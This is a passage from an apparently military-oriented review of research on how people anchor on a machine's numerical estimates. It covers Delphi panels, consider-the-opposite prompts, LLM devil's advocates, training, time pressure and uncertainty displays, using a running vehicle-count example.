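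Treating the machine as an ordinary panel member would weaken its pull, perhaps too much. The average of 170, 200, 230 and 320 is 230, which gives the machine a weight of 0.25. With the error sizes assumed for the valley, the error in the section's reported figure would then have a standard deviation of 46 vehicles. That is better than 60 for the officers alone, but worse than the 33 they would get with the best weight of 0.69. Adding officers would increase the error, because each one lowers the machine's weight further, even if they are all looking at the same images. Equal weights are a good default when the machine has no track record, for the same reason SPI-M-O weighted its epidemic models equally. A headquarters that has records should average the officers' figures first, then combine that average with the machine's figure.

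That combination should use the officers' first answers. Suppose that in the second round they move 32% of the way to the machine's figure, as people did in Noti and Chen's experiment, and reach 238. Weighting 238 against the machine's 320 gives 295 instead of 283, because the section has counted the machine's figure twice, in the officers' revised figures and again in the formula. The second round is still useful because it can bring out what individual officers know, since one who stays at 170 after seeing 320 may know about a decoy.

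Labeling each estimate with the evidence it rests on seems more useful here than hiding which row is the machine's. Hiding it would stop the officers from deferring to the machine's estimate or dismissing it because it came from a machine. But they also wouldn't know that the machine had used the same overhead images as they had, and that its agreement with them therefore proved little. In a section of three, people will guess whose figures are whose anyway.

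A system that can explain its estimate could also follow Dalkey and Helmer's original rule. It would first show the officers what it had taken into account, such as a column on the northern road, and withhold its estimate of 320 until they had revised theirs. Whether this would reduce anchoring is an open question, but it would be easy to test.

### From weeks to half an hour

The original Delphi study took more than a month. OTexts' *The Delphi method* says that two or three rounds are usually enough, but that they can almost never be completed in the hours or minutes a meeting might take. Much of the delay comes from waiting for forms. Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975) explains that the method moves work from the respondents to a small team that writes the questionnaires and summarizes the replies, so the panel can go no faster than that team.

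Software removes most of the waiting. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, expected that within a few years each expert would have a console, and a computer would calculate the group's answer and send it back. A planning system could easily do this now. Three officers estimating one well-defined quantity could answer the four questions in a few minutes, talk for a quarter of an hour and answer again. At a rough guess, the whole procedure would take half an hour. An IDEA exercise that covers many questions with scattered experts takes far longer.

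If the section has only ten minutes, it can skip the discussion. The private answers protect it from anchoring on the machine's number or the colonel's, and averaging them takes seconds.

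## Car experts asked to argue against a price

Consider-the-opposite, which has people argue against a number before they judge, is meant for officers who have already seen the machine's figure, when hiding it no longer helps. In the best-known test of the technique, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car experts to value a dented ten-year-old Opel. Their paper, *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, reports that a suggested price moved the experts' estimates about a third as much if they first had to argue against that price.

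### One Opel, two prices

An experimenter drove a 1987 Opel Kadett to the workplaces of 44 mechanics and 16 dealers in Germany, most of whom had worked in the trade for more than ten years. He told each one that his girlfriend had dented the car and he wondered whether it was worth fixing. He gave the mileage and said he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks, to half the experts, or 5,000, to the other half. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks for someone selling it to a dealer and 4,500 for someone buying it from one, so each anchor lay 500 marks outside that range. The experts, who could inspect the car throughout, said whether the suggested price was too high or too low and then gave their own.

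Half of them got an extra question before their estimate. The experimenter said that a friend had thought the price too high (or too low, if it was 2,800) and asked what argued against it. These are the average estimates, in marks:

| | Heard 2,800 | Heard 5,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra question | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Argued against the price | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Asking the question cut the gap by two thirds. The anchoring index, calculated from averages instead of medians, fell from 0.47 to 0.16. The reduction was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because each group had only 15 experts.

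It is less clear that arguing helped the experts value the car more accurately. Among those who heard 5,000, the ones who did not argue averaged 3,563, inside the independent expert's range, while the ones who argued averaged 3,130, below it. Arguing did bring the experts who heard 2,800 closer to the range. The experiment is good evidence that arguing reduced the effect of the suggested price, but one person's valuation is too unreliable a standard for judging accuracy well.

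The extra question also gave the experts a second opinion. An expert told that a friend thinks 5,000 is too much might have lowered the estimate for that reason alone. Mussweiler and colleagues considered a related objection, that the experts were being polite to a possible customer and the question freed them to disagree. They replied that the question also raised the low estimates, and a higher valuation would not have offended the owner anyway. This is a fair reply about politeness, but it doesn't rule out the friend's influence, because the friend thought the price was too low in one group and too high in the other.

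### What the arguments were supposed to do

The remedy came from selective accessibility theory. According to that theory, people who consider whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks think of Mercedes and BMWs. Asking them why 40,000 might be too high should also bring small hatchbacks to mind.

This would explain why arguing against a price reduces anchoring when warnings don't. Timothy Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that people stayed just as anchored after a warning that described the bias and its direction. People have to know how large a bias is to correct for it deliberately, but they can argue against a car's price using only what they know about cars.

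Mussweiler and colleagues had one piece of evidence that the arguments themselves reduced anchoring. Among the experts who argued against 5,000 marks, those who gave more arguments tended to give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.39, short of the usual level of significance). But experts who already thought little of the car would find more to say against a high price, so their low estimate may have led to the arguments. Among those who argued against 2,800 marks, the number of arguments was not reliably related to the estimate. These experts gave 1.33 arguments on average, compared with 2.67 for the high price, probably because 2,800 seemed about right to them.

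### Arguments push whichever way they point

In the second study, 31 students at the University of Würzburg estimated the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated to run. They first judged whether each chance was above or below an anchor of 20% or 80%. The researchers said the anchors came from something like a wheel of fortune, so the students had no reason to take them as anyone's opinion. Some students then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and some listed none. The table gives their average answers, in standard deviations above or below the overall average for each question.

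| Arguments listed | Saw 20% | Saw 80% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.39 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| That it would happen | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| That it would not | −0.67 | −0.26 | 0.41 |

The arguments moved everyone's answers, but they did not significantly change the gap between students who saw the high anchor and those who saw the low one. So arguing seems to add a second effect rather than free people from the anchor. The two cancel only if they work in opposite directions with about the same strength. Here arguing had the stronger effect, so students who saw 80% and argued that the event would not happen ended up with lower estimates than students who saw 20% and argued that it would. With ten or eleven students per group, only the general pattern deserves much trust.

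That pattern is a serious problem for a headquarters. The experimenters chose each anchor, so they knew which way it was wrong. A headquarters doesn't know whether a machine's figure of 320 vehicles is too high or too low, and if it did, it could correct the figure directly. The students' arguments against an event lowered their answers by about 0.45 standard deviations. If officers' answers vary with a standard deviation of 60 vehicles, a prompt to explain why 320 is too high would lower their estimates by about 27 vehicles. A careful section that would have reported 283 would report 256. The section would make the same mistake every time it saw the prompt, so its typical error would rise from 33 vehicles to 43. Mussweiler and colleagues concede in a footnote that people may correct for an influence that doesn't exist and so spoil an accurate judgment.

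A fairer prompt, which none of these experiments tried, would ask for one reason why 320 is too high and one why it is too low. The two reasons might largely cancel out in the officer's best guess, but they could still widen the range. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1980 that people who listed arguments against their own answers became less overconfident.

### Emails and ratings in the British public sector

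Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, tested a much lighter version in an online survey of 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom, with no experimenter waiting for an answer. In one task, people set the maximum number of working days for replying to citizens' emails, after considering whether it should be more or less than a given number, either 2 or 90. In the other, they rated a subordinate out of 100 after reading that last year's rating was 51 or 91. Some participants first had to type two reasons why the number might be too low or too high.

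| Task | Prompt | Low anchor | High anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer an email | None | 3.7 | 23.7 | 20.0 |
| Days to answer an email | Two reasons | 5.2 | 19.0 | 13.8 |
| Performance rating | None | 69.7 | 88.2 | 18.6 |
| Performance rating | Two reasons | 71.7 | 81.6 | 9.8 |

The prompt removed 31% of the gap in the first task and 47% in the second. These reductions are smaller than the car experts' two thirds, but they come from a sample twenty times as large and probably give a better idea of how much a text box in a planning system could help.

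The effect also differed between managers and other employees. Among those who saw 90 days, managers answered about 19 without the prompt and 18 with it, while other employees answered 26 without it and 19 with it. Nagtegaal and colleagues suggest that managers may have known the legal background, since British freedom of information law gives most public bodies 20 days to respond. People who already have a reference point have less anchoring for the prompt to remove. With the low rating, only the managers adjusted significantly. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the differences may not replicate.

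Neither task had a correct answer, and in the ratings task the anchor was evidence, because someone who earned 91 last year is more likely to deserve a high rating this year than someone who earned 51. Some of the influence that the prompt removed may therefore have been sensible. The same ambiguity affects *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, which found that arguing against a supplier's high past scores lowered people's rating of its costs from 6.21 to 5.75 but did not significantly change their rating of its service.

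Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for two reasons because, in informal trials, people found two easily and then slowed down at the third. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker had shown in 2002 that listing two reasons reduced hindsight bias, the feeling of having known the outcome all along, while listing ten did not. People who struggle to find reasons against a number may take the difficulty as a sign that it is right. A form that requires five objections to 320 could therefore leave an officer more convinced of it.

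### The remedy held up better than its theory

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, the preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, is the largest controlled comparison of ways to change anchoring. Debiasing weakened anchoring, which agrees with the "Fifty Years" meta-analysis of published studies. Cognitive load (extra demands on people's attention) strengthened it, as did more extreme anchors. Putting a page break between the anchor and the estimate did little or nothing. Removing 320 from a planning system's screen before officers type their own figure is therefore unlikely to help much if they have already read it.

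The overall pattern fitted selective accessibility poorly. Insufficient adjustment fitted the pattern better, as did the view that a number moves people more when their own sense of the quantity is vague. The adjustment model has had its own failures, so the metastudy does not settle which explanation is right, but the remedy now has better support than selective accessibility, the theory that led to it.

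It might also work because an objection to 320 makes an officer who has stopped adjusting go a bit further. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two more possible reasons. People who have considered an opposing possibility may split the difference between it and the original one, or they may feel less certain and retreat to a middle answer.

These explanations predict different failures. If the arguments work by reminding people of neglected facts, they should improve the estimate of an officer who remembers the empty assembly area but not of one who knows nothing about the valley. If people are just splitting the difference, a flimsy reason would move them as far as a good one, and the commander would learn nothing about the enemy from the change. Nobody has tested which explanation holds for machine estimates. A headquarters could do so using past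 estimates whose true values are now known, by checking whether officers who gave checkable reasons improved more than officers who wrote "could be decoys".

Most officers on an operation have other things to think about, and there is conflicting evidence on whether this cognitive load affects anchoring. Röseler (2024) reports three replications with 657 people in which neither load nor a forewarning changed the size of the anchoring effect, and urges caution about all such findings. Even if load doesn't affect anchoring, a busy officer has less attention for thinking of objections.

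### Counter-arguments from a machine

Software can now prompt people for arguments or write the arguments itself. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British company that applies psychology to public policy, compared the two approaches in August 2025 in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, a study of 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. One task was to estimate how many babies are born in the US each day, after judging whether the number was above or below either 100 or 50,000. The true figure is about 9,900. One group had no AI, a second could chat with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, and a third had to send it at least one message. A fourth group also had to send a message, but BIT told the model to withhold answers and ask reflective questions, such as what the person was assuming.

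Without AI, the high anchor raised the median answer by about 24,000. The increase was only about 2,000 among people who had to consult the ordinary chatbot and about 9,600 among those who could choose to open it. Among people who got reflective questions, it was about 19,600, which was not significantly different from the increase without AI.

So the model reduced anchoring mainly when it was allowed to give an answer. This is unsurprising for a fact the model already knew, but it helps little with the valley's vehicle count, which nobody can look up, because the chatbot's answer would just be another machine estimate. The comparison is also flawed, because 94% of the people without AI finished the survey but only 65% of those with the reflective chatbot did. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, the dropouts could account for some of the differences or even reverse them. The reflective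 questions were also general, and asking directly for reasons against the number might have worked better.

A model could write the objections for officers who can't think of any, but fluent arguments persuade people whether or not they are right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions, and reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Those explanations argued for a prediction, but there is no obvious reason why well-written arguments against one would be easier to judge.

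Experiments with groups have had mixed results. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) describes a language model that played devil's advocate while a group discussed another AI's recommendation. People found it useful for deciding how far to trust that AI. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review, cites a study in which a devil's advocate that mainly challenged the group's majority had limited effect on how well the group used AI advice. People who treated it as a person felt challenged and became less willing to discuss. Both results could hold if people accept a machine's criticism of another machine more easily than its criticism of their colleagues. That would favour a system that criticises the 320 and leaves the section to examine its own reasoning.

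*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes criticising only when it seems necessary. Its assistant shows a supporting explanation to people whose trust is low and a counter-explanation to people whose trust is high. The counter-explanation comes from ten answers the model generated beforehand, so there is none to show if all ten agree. The counter-explanation is therefore most likely to be missing when the model is confidently wrong, which is when people need it most.

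A model asked to argue against a number can also be anchored by it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested language models for human-like biases and found that giving them more room to reason did not reduce anchoring. Telling them to restate the anchor before answering reduced anchoring on all five test questions, but the effect was modest and not statistically significant, and anchoring increased in one model, DeepSeek-V3. A model that reads "320" and then argues against it may raise only objections that would bring the figure down to 300.

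A machine critic would probably be most useful if it supplied facts that an officer can check, such as the age of the images or the number of vehicles it identified with low confidence. These facts would be useful whether or not they reduced anchoring.

### Training instead of prompts

Training might have a lasting effect, so that people don't need a prompt every time. In the best-known attempt, in 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people watch a video or play a computer game that taught them about several biases that matter in intelligence analysis, including anchoring. A single session reduced the biases, and some of the benefit remained two months later. The game, which gave people practice and feedback, worked better than the video.

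Later evidence is more mixed. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge found that business students who had done such training made better choices in a case exercise that did not mention it. The exercise tested confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, so the result is only weak evidence about anchoring. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite a 2018 study of public employees in which an educational intervention did not overcome anchoring, and a 2016 study in which consider-the-opposite worked online as part of a training process.

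Warnings about a particular machine may help more than lessons about bias in general. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments with medical decisions and found that warning people about an AI's errors made them less likely to pick up its biases. This fits the metastudy's finding that less informative anchors had weaker effects. A section that knows how often the machine has counted decoys as vehicles has a good reason to adjust its estimate away from 320 and can judge roughly how far.

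### Reasons an officer can give in a minute

The remedy is quick enough to use several times an hour. In BIT's survey, people with the reflective chatbot took just under four minutes longer than people without AI, or about 45 seconds for each of the five tasks where they could use it. The true difference may be larger, because many people gave up before the end. An officer would probably need one to two minutes to type two reasons, and less than a minute to say them aloud.

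The more likely failure is that people stop paying attention to the prompt. *When Experts and Students Disagree* tested prompts of this kind in a chatbot that helps doctors with prognoses. The ten students in the study often overlooked them, while the three clinicians valued them. Thirteen people are too few to show much, but officers who had to fill in a box on a screen they open every hour would soon copy the same two reasons from the last shift. Asking only when the stakes are high, or when the estimate is close to a threshold such as 350 vehicles, would keep the question rare enough that officers read it.

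Officers who know nothing about the valley have no reasons to give, and in the metastudy, people who felt they knew less were also more anchored. A better number may help these officers more than a better question. A meta-analysis of legal judgments, quoted by Palo Alto University, concluded that debiasing seemed to limit anchoring but that the data were too scarce to base policy on. It suggested giving judges a meaningful figure, such as the average award in similar cases. For the section, the equivalent would be the number of vehicles that enemy units of this type have usually had.

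Officers who have already written down their own estimate need a different prompt, because they tend to cling to it. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes an interface in which people name features of a case that might make their own prediction wrong, then say how confident they are. An officer who wrote 200 and then saw the machine's 320 could spend the minute on why 200 might be too low. If the machine's estimates are more accurate, most officers don't move far enough toward them.

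## Pathologists and student-grade predictors working against a countdown

All four remedies take time, from a few seconds to read an interval to half an hour for a panel of officers. If haste also makes people follow a machine's number more closely, a staff needs the remedies most when it has the least time for them. Experiments with time limits only partly support that worry. People who see the machine's answer first usually follow it more closely when rushed, but the shift is modest and partly sensible. People who have already given their own answer may follow the machine less when rushed.

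### Ten seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 professionals who work with tissue samples, 15 of whom had more than 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Pathologists routinely make this estimate by eye because counting the cells takes too long. The estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample holds too few tumour cells.

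Two weeks later the participants judged the same images again, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI, a working system that detected and classified cells, was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
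| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Fitted weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Fitted weight on the person's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Average reliance | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The fitted weights come from a regression that predicts the final estimate from the person's first one and the AI's. Reliance is a relative of weight of advice that always stays between 0 and 1. If $I$ is the first estimate, $A$ the AI's and $F$ the final one, it is

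$$\frac{|F-I|}{|F-A|+|F-I|}$$

Both measures rose under the countdown. If an intelligence section first estimated 200 vehicles and then applied these weights to a machine estimate of 320, it would report 249 without a countdown and 258 with one.

AI help improved accuracy overall, and the countdown did less damage when the AI was there. But laboratories act on individual estimates, and one kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted a judgment as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. Participants followed the AI across that line 67 times. In 29 cases this corrected their judgment, and in 38 it made a correct judgment wrong. Those 38 were about 7% of all the judgments made with AI, and the share was the same with and without the countdown. Advice that reduces the average error can therefore still push people to the wrong side of a threshold, which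 matters to a commander who needs to know whether there are more than 350 vehicles.

The overturned judgments were 27.8 points from the truth under the countdown and 19.4 points without it. Each condition had 19 such cases, and the errors within each varied by about 20 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

### What the pathology experiment leaves open

People's estimates vary when they judge the same image twice, and no group in this experiment judged the images a second time without the AI. We therefore can't tell how much of the change between rounds the AI caused. The reliance formula makes this worse because it ignores direction. A pathologist who says 40% in the first round, sees the AI's 60% and then says 30% has moved away from the AI, but the formula gives a reliance of 0.25. Rushed estimates probably vary more, which would raise measured reliance and lower the weight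 on the first estimate even if the AI's influence had not changed.

The fitted weight on the AI was 0.74 where its estimate was closer to the truth than the person's first one, and 0.30 where it was further away. This suggests that participants could often tell good advice from bad. But the same problem applies here, because a first estimate that was badly off would probably have improved on a second look even without the AI.

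Rosbach and colleagues did not test a remedy either. Participants had recorded their own estimates two weeks earlier, but in the second round they saw the AI's figure on the screen with each image, so in practice the procedure was advice-first. It is unknown whether an interval, a second model or a fresh private estimate would have brought the weight back down from 0.48. The researchers add that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, not from a timer on each one; staff officers face both kinds.

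Experience offered some protection. Reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale of years in the profession, so someone with more than 15 years relied on it about 0.18 less than an equally confident newcomer. The estimate for newcomers is uncertain because only two participants had less than five years' experience. Relying less on the AI also means ignoring some of its good advice.

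### Passing or failing in 10 to 25 seconds

If people anchor more when rushed, giving them more time should reduce anchoring. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 47 online workers, who predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts such as past failures, absences and weekly hours of study. An AI showed them its prediction for each student. Participants first practised on 15 students, learned the right answers and were told that the AI was 85% accurate, as it was on those 15.

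In the test that followed, participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each of 36 students and could not move on early. The researchers had secretly reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions about 10% of the time, however long they had. The extra seconds seem to have helped people act on what they knew when the AI was plainly wrong. The statistical evidence is weak, because the 95% interval for the effect of each extra second barely excludes zero.

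Giving everyone more time is rarely possible, so Rastogi and colleagues worked out how to share a fixed amount. Let $q$ be the chance that the AI is right about a case. Suppose extra time makes people less likely to agree with the AI, by $a$ when it is wrong and by $b$ when it is right. In a yes-or-no task, their chance of a correct answer then changes by

$$(1-q)\,a - q\,b$$

The gain shrinks as $q$ rises, so extra time should go to the cases where the AI is least likely to be right. Extra time helps when $q$ is below $a/(a+b)$ and hurts when it is above. If $a$ is 0.19, the rise in the first experiment, and $b$ is 0.05, which is a guess, the threshold is 79%.

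In the second experiment, 479 people each judged 40 students. The researchers withheld three useful facts from the AI so that people had information it lacked. They used the AI's stated probability as a stand-in for $q$ and split the cases into 20 high-confidence and 20 low-confidence ones. The last column gives accuracy on the low-confidence cases that the AI got wrong.

| Time per student | All cases | AI unsure and wrong |
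|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds, no AI | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| About 18 seconds throughout | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| 25 seconds if the AI was unsure, 10 if confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, and people saw whether the AI was unsure | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Only the last group did significantly better when the AI was unsure and wrong, and it regained less than a third of the accuracy lost from seeing the AI's answer. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group. The AI alone was right 60% of the time.

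These results are weak evidence that extra time by itself reduces anchoring. People who got the extra seconds without an explanation did hardly better on those cases than people who got 18 seconds for every case. The label saying that the AI was unsure may account for most of the improvement, but no group saw the label without the variable timing, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A planning system could display the label without adding any time.

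Unexplained timing may also have done harm. When the AI was confident, people whose time varied with its confidence agreed with it in 84% of cases, compared with about 88% in the groups with constant or random timing. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that long pauses on the doubtful cases made the AI look worse than it was.

### Is it a bias to believe what you were told?

The economist Jason Collins objects to the word "bias" in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (2025). He points out that participants were told the AI was 85% accurate and then saw it perform that well during practice. In the first experiment's test, it was right 58% of the time because of the reversed answers and harder cases. Someone who trusts an honest-looking claim about accuracy is using information, even if the claim turns out to be false.

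The arithmetic supports Collins. Suppose a participant is right 62% of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the participant should expect the AI to be right in 78% of their disagreements, and so should defer to it. At the AI's real accuracy in the second experiment, the two were about equally likely to be right when they disagreed.

A similar calculation makes the pathologists' behaviour under the countdown look sensible too. Their unaided error grew from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they were rushed, and people should give the machine more weight when their own error is larger. If 0.41 was the right weight without a clock, the right weight with one would be about 0.47, and the participants gave it 0.48. This assumes that the AI's errors were independent of theirs and that 0.41 was right to begin with, which nobody has shown. Still,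 a rushed officer may be right to rely a little more on the machine.

Collins also doubts the evidence. The researchers did not preregister their analysis or publish their data, and disagreement with the unaltered predictions was so low that Collins suspects a mistake in the chart. A yes-or-no task also shows only whether people agree with the AI, so an observer cannot tell people who start from its answer and fail to adjust from those who defer to it unless they notice a clear reason not to.

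Collins goes further and argues that people usually adjust too much. The essay reanalyses an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey in which people could change a model's forecasts. The changes made no difference to accuracy in one group and reduced it in another. The essay also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

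That is a fair reading of the average case, and it agrees with the research on advice. It is less reassuring for a headquarters, where the stated accuracy may come from exercises or an earlier campaign and no longer hold, so officers could reasonably follow the machine and still be wrong.

### Clocks and the order of advice

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues tested two of the procedures under time pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). In the main experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary sick aliens by following written rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the participants saw no timer. The others saw one that allowed 60 seconds per alien and turned red when the time was up, though they could carry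 on. An inferior medicine earned half a point for accuracy. Overreliance is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people matched in their final choices.

| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no AI | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, advice-first | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy, independent-first | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Seconds per alien, advice-first | 76 | 41 |
| Seconds per alien, independent-first | 79 | 55 |
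| Overreliance, advice-first | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Overreliance, independent-first | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The timer made advice-first participants much more likely to accept poor recommendations. It had a smaller effect on independent-first participants, who answered before seeing the advice, but they took 14 seconds longer per alien, a long delay when cases are queuing. At these speeds an advice-first participant would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and an independent-first one about 22, with nearly the same accuracy. A staff with many minor estimates and a decent machine might well choose advice-first and save the slower order for the few important ones.

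An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no significant rise in overreliance under time pressure. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and those who had worked against the timer kept their hurried habits after it disappeared, which may explain the result. Officers who have just had a frantic hour may likewise go on accepting the machine's figures at the same pace after the pressure eases.

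In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Cao, Gomez and Huang separately limited the time people had to give their own first answer and the time they had to weigh the AI's. The tasks included estimating counts, which is close to estimating numbers of vehicles. People followed the AI more when they had longer to weigh its answer, and otherwise tended to stay with their own. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task.

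Time pressure may therefore make people keep whichever answer they already hold. An officer who first sees the machine's figure of 320 would keep it when time runs out, and one who had already written down 200 would keep that instead. If so, haste causes overreliance under advice-first and underreliance under independent-first, and an independent-first headquarters should protect the minute after the machine's figure appears as carefully as the minute before. This interpretation draws on several experiments, none of which tested it.

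Studies of people watching for targets also conflict. In a simulated drone task run by Stephen Rice and David Keller, people under time pressure relied more on the automated aid, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, found that operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone.

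Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, and Rosbach and colleagues cite their work as a case of people relying on a machine less when rushed. Their paper, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, reports that time pressure never improved overall performance. The aid reduced the harm from time pressure only if its advice came after the person's own assessment, so order can matter even in decisions this short. In another luggage experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, high time pressure cut accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mostly because people missed more targets. They were also slightly less accurate with the automated aid than without it.

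In the one military planning task among these studies, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people matched missiles to missions. They used the automation more often when time was short, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

On longer tasks, whether it is better to use a model early or late can depend on the time available. Claire Fu describes an experiment by Jiayin Zhi at the University of Chicago in which people wrote an argumentative essay from a set of documents, which took about 20 minutes in trials. With 10 minutes, people who had a language model from the start wrote better essays than those who got it late or not at all. With 30 minutes, the late and no-model groups did better. The task is closer to a staff's written assessment of what the enemy intends than to a vehicle count.

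The evidence that haste increases reliance is too mixed to treat the link as settled, as some researchers now do. *Offloading Score* (2026) judges measures of reliance on AI partly by whether they come out higher for programmers with one hour than for those with four. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* supports the link in work like passport control, where officers may have 40 to 70 seconds per traveller. But the four studies by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues failed to find stronger anchoring under time pressure, and a study of shoppers' price judgments found no significant effect of time pressure.

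### Choosing which estimates get the extra minutes

Staff who don't have time to examine every estimate slowly have to choose which ones to spend time on, and a planning system could make that choice automatically if it had a good signal of which estimates need closer examination.

The machine's own uncertainty is the easiest signal to get, because it comes with the estimate. It does not have to be well calibrated, because a rule that sends the widest fifth of ranges for a second look needs only wider ranges to go with worse estimates, as they did in Qin and Andriushchenko's tests of language models. The rule fails when the machine is confidently wrong, as it would be about good decoys. In Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, people working without the AI were right only 29.8% of the time on the cases where it was confident and wrong, even with 25 seconds. More time with the same evidence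 would have helped them little. An officer in that position needs a different source of evidence, such as the fuel deliveries.

Disagreement between the officer and the machine is a second possible trigger, but it requires the officer to answer first and does not fire when both have made the same mistake. Using data from the pathology experiment, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, found that participants relied more on the AI's advice when it resembled their own mistaken first estimate. The countdown weakened this tendency but raised reliance overall.

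The commander's threshold could serve as a third trigger. Under the 17% rule, the section should recommend sending the second battalion once the section's combined estimate passes about 318 vehicles, assuming a standard deviation of 33. A few more minutes could change the recommendation if the estimate is 310, but almost certainly not if it is 200. However, this trigger relies on the estimate it is meant to check. If the enemy has hidden half of its vehicles under trees, the estimate may be 200, well below the threshold, and nobody will look again.

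A system could also slow down only the people who tend to accept poor advice. In Swaroop and colleagues' study, how often someone accepted poor advice in the first ten minutes predicted how often they did so in the next ten. Under the timer, the half who accepted it most often were right on 55% of hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half did no better when they answered first. The analysis was exploratory, and anchoring on one question hardly predicts anchoring on another, so the pattern may hold only within one repeated task. It might still be useful for officers who make the same kind of estimate every day.

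Whatever triggers a pause, officers should see the reason for it, since unexplained pauses seem to have reduced deserved trust in the student-grade AI. The system should also pick a few estimates at random for a second look, including ones that set off no alarm. Suppose a headquarters makes 100 estimates a day, and a quick look takes 30 seconds and a proper one five minutes. Examining all of them properly would take more than eight hours. Properly examining the 20 most doubtful and eight of the others, chosen at random, and giving the rest a quick look would take just under three. The random eight would show how often the machine is wrong when its estimates appear reliable.

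## Air defence, helicopter landings and target recognition: uncertainty displays in time-critical tasks

Few researchers have tested uncertainty displays on military or rescue tasks that people must finish quickly. In the experiments closest to real operations, the displays changed what people chose more than how often they were right. None of these experiments measured anchoring, because participants classified aircraft or soldiers or picked landing sites, and never estimated a quantity after seeing a high or low figure.

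### Unknown aircraft on the screen

In air defence, an operator may have a few minutes to work out from uncertain sensor data whether an approaching object is a threat. Riveiro and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*, gave 22 experienced air traffic operators a prototype screen for this task. One group saw only the sensor data, while the other also saw how uncertain the data were. Line thickness showed the accuracy of each reading, semi-transparent circles covered the area where each object might be, and a number between 0 and 1 gave the quality of each object's track.

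Operators who saw the uncertainty needed significantly fewer attempts to settle on an object's identity. They took no longer and did not report a heavier workload. But they were no more confident, and no more accurate as measured by threats caught, threats missed or false alarms. They also gave objects higher priority and labelled more of them hostile or suspect.

Riveiro and colleagues suggest that the operators assumed the worst because safety was at stake. The students given a worst-case wind speed also shifted their estimates towards it, but they saw only the dangerous end of a range. The operators saw circles that extended equally in every direction, so their caution probably came from them and not from the display.

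It may also have been justified. An operator who thinks that missing an attacker is ten times as bad as a false alert should raise the alert whenever the chance of an attack is above about 9%. A track that looks harmless but is based on poor data could easily exceed that threshold. "Suspect" also expresses doubt, so operators who saw more uncertainty had good reason to use it more. Extra "hostile" labels are harder to defend, since they can get a friendly crew killed.

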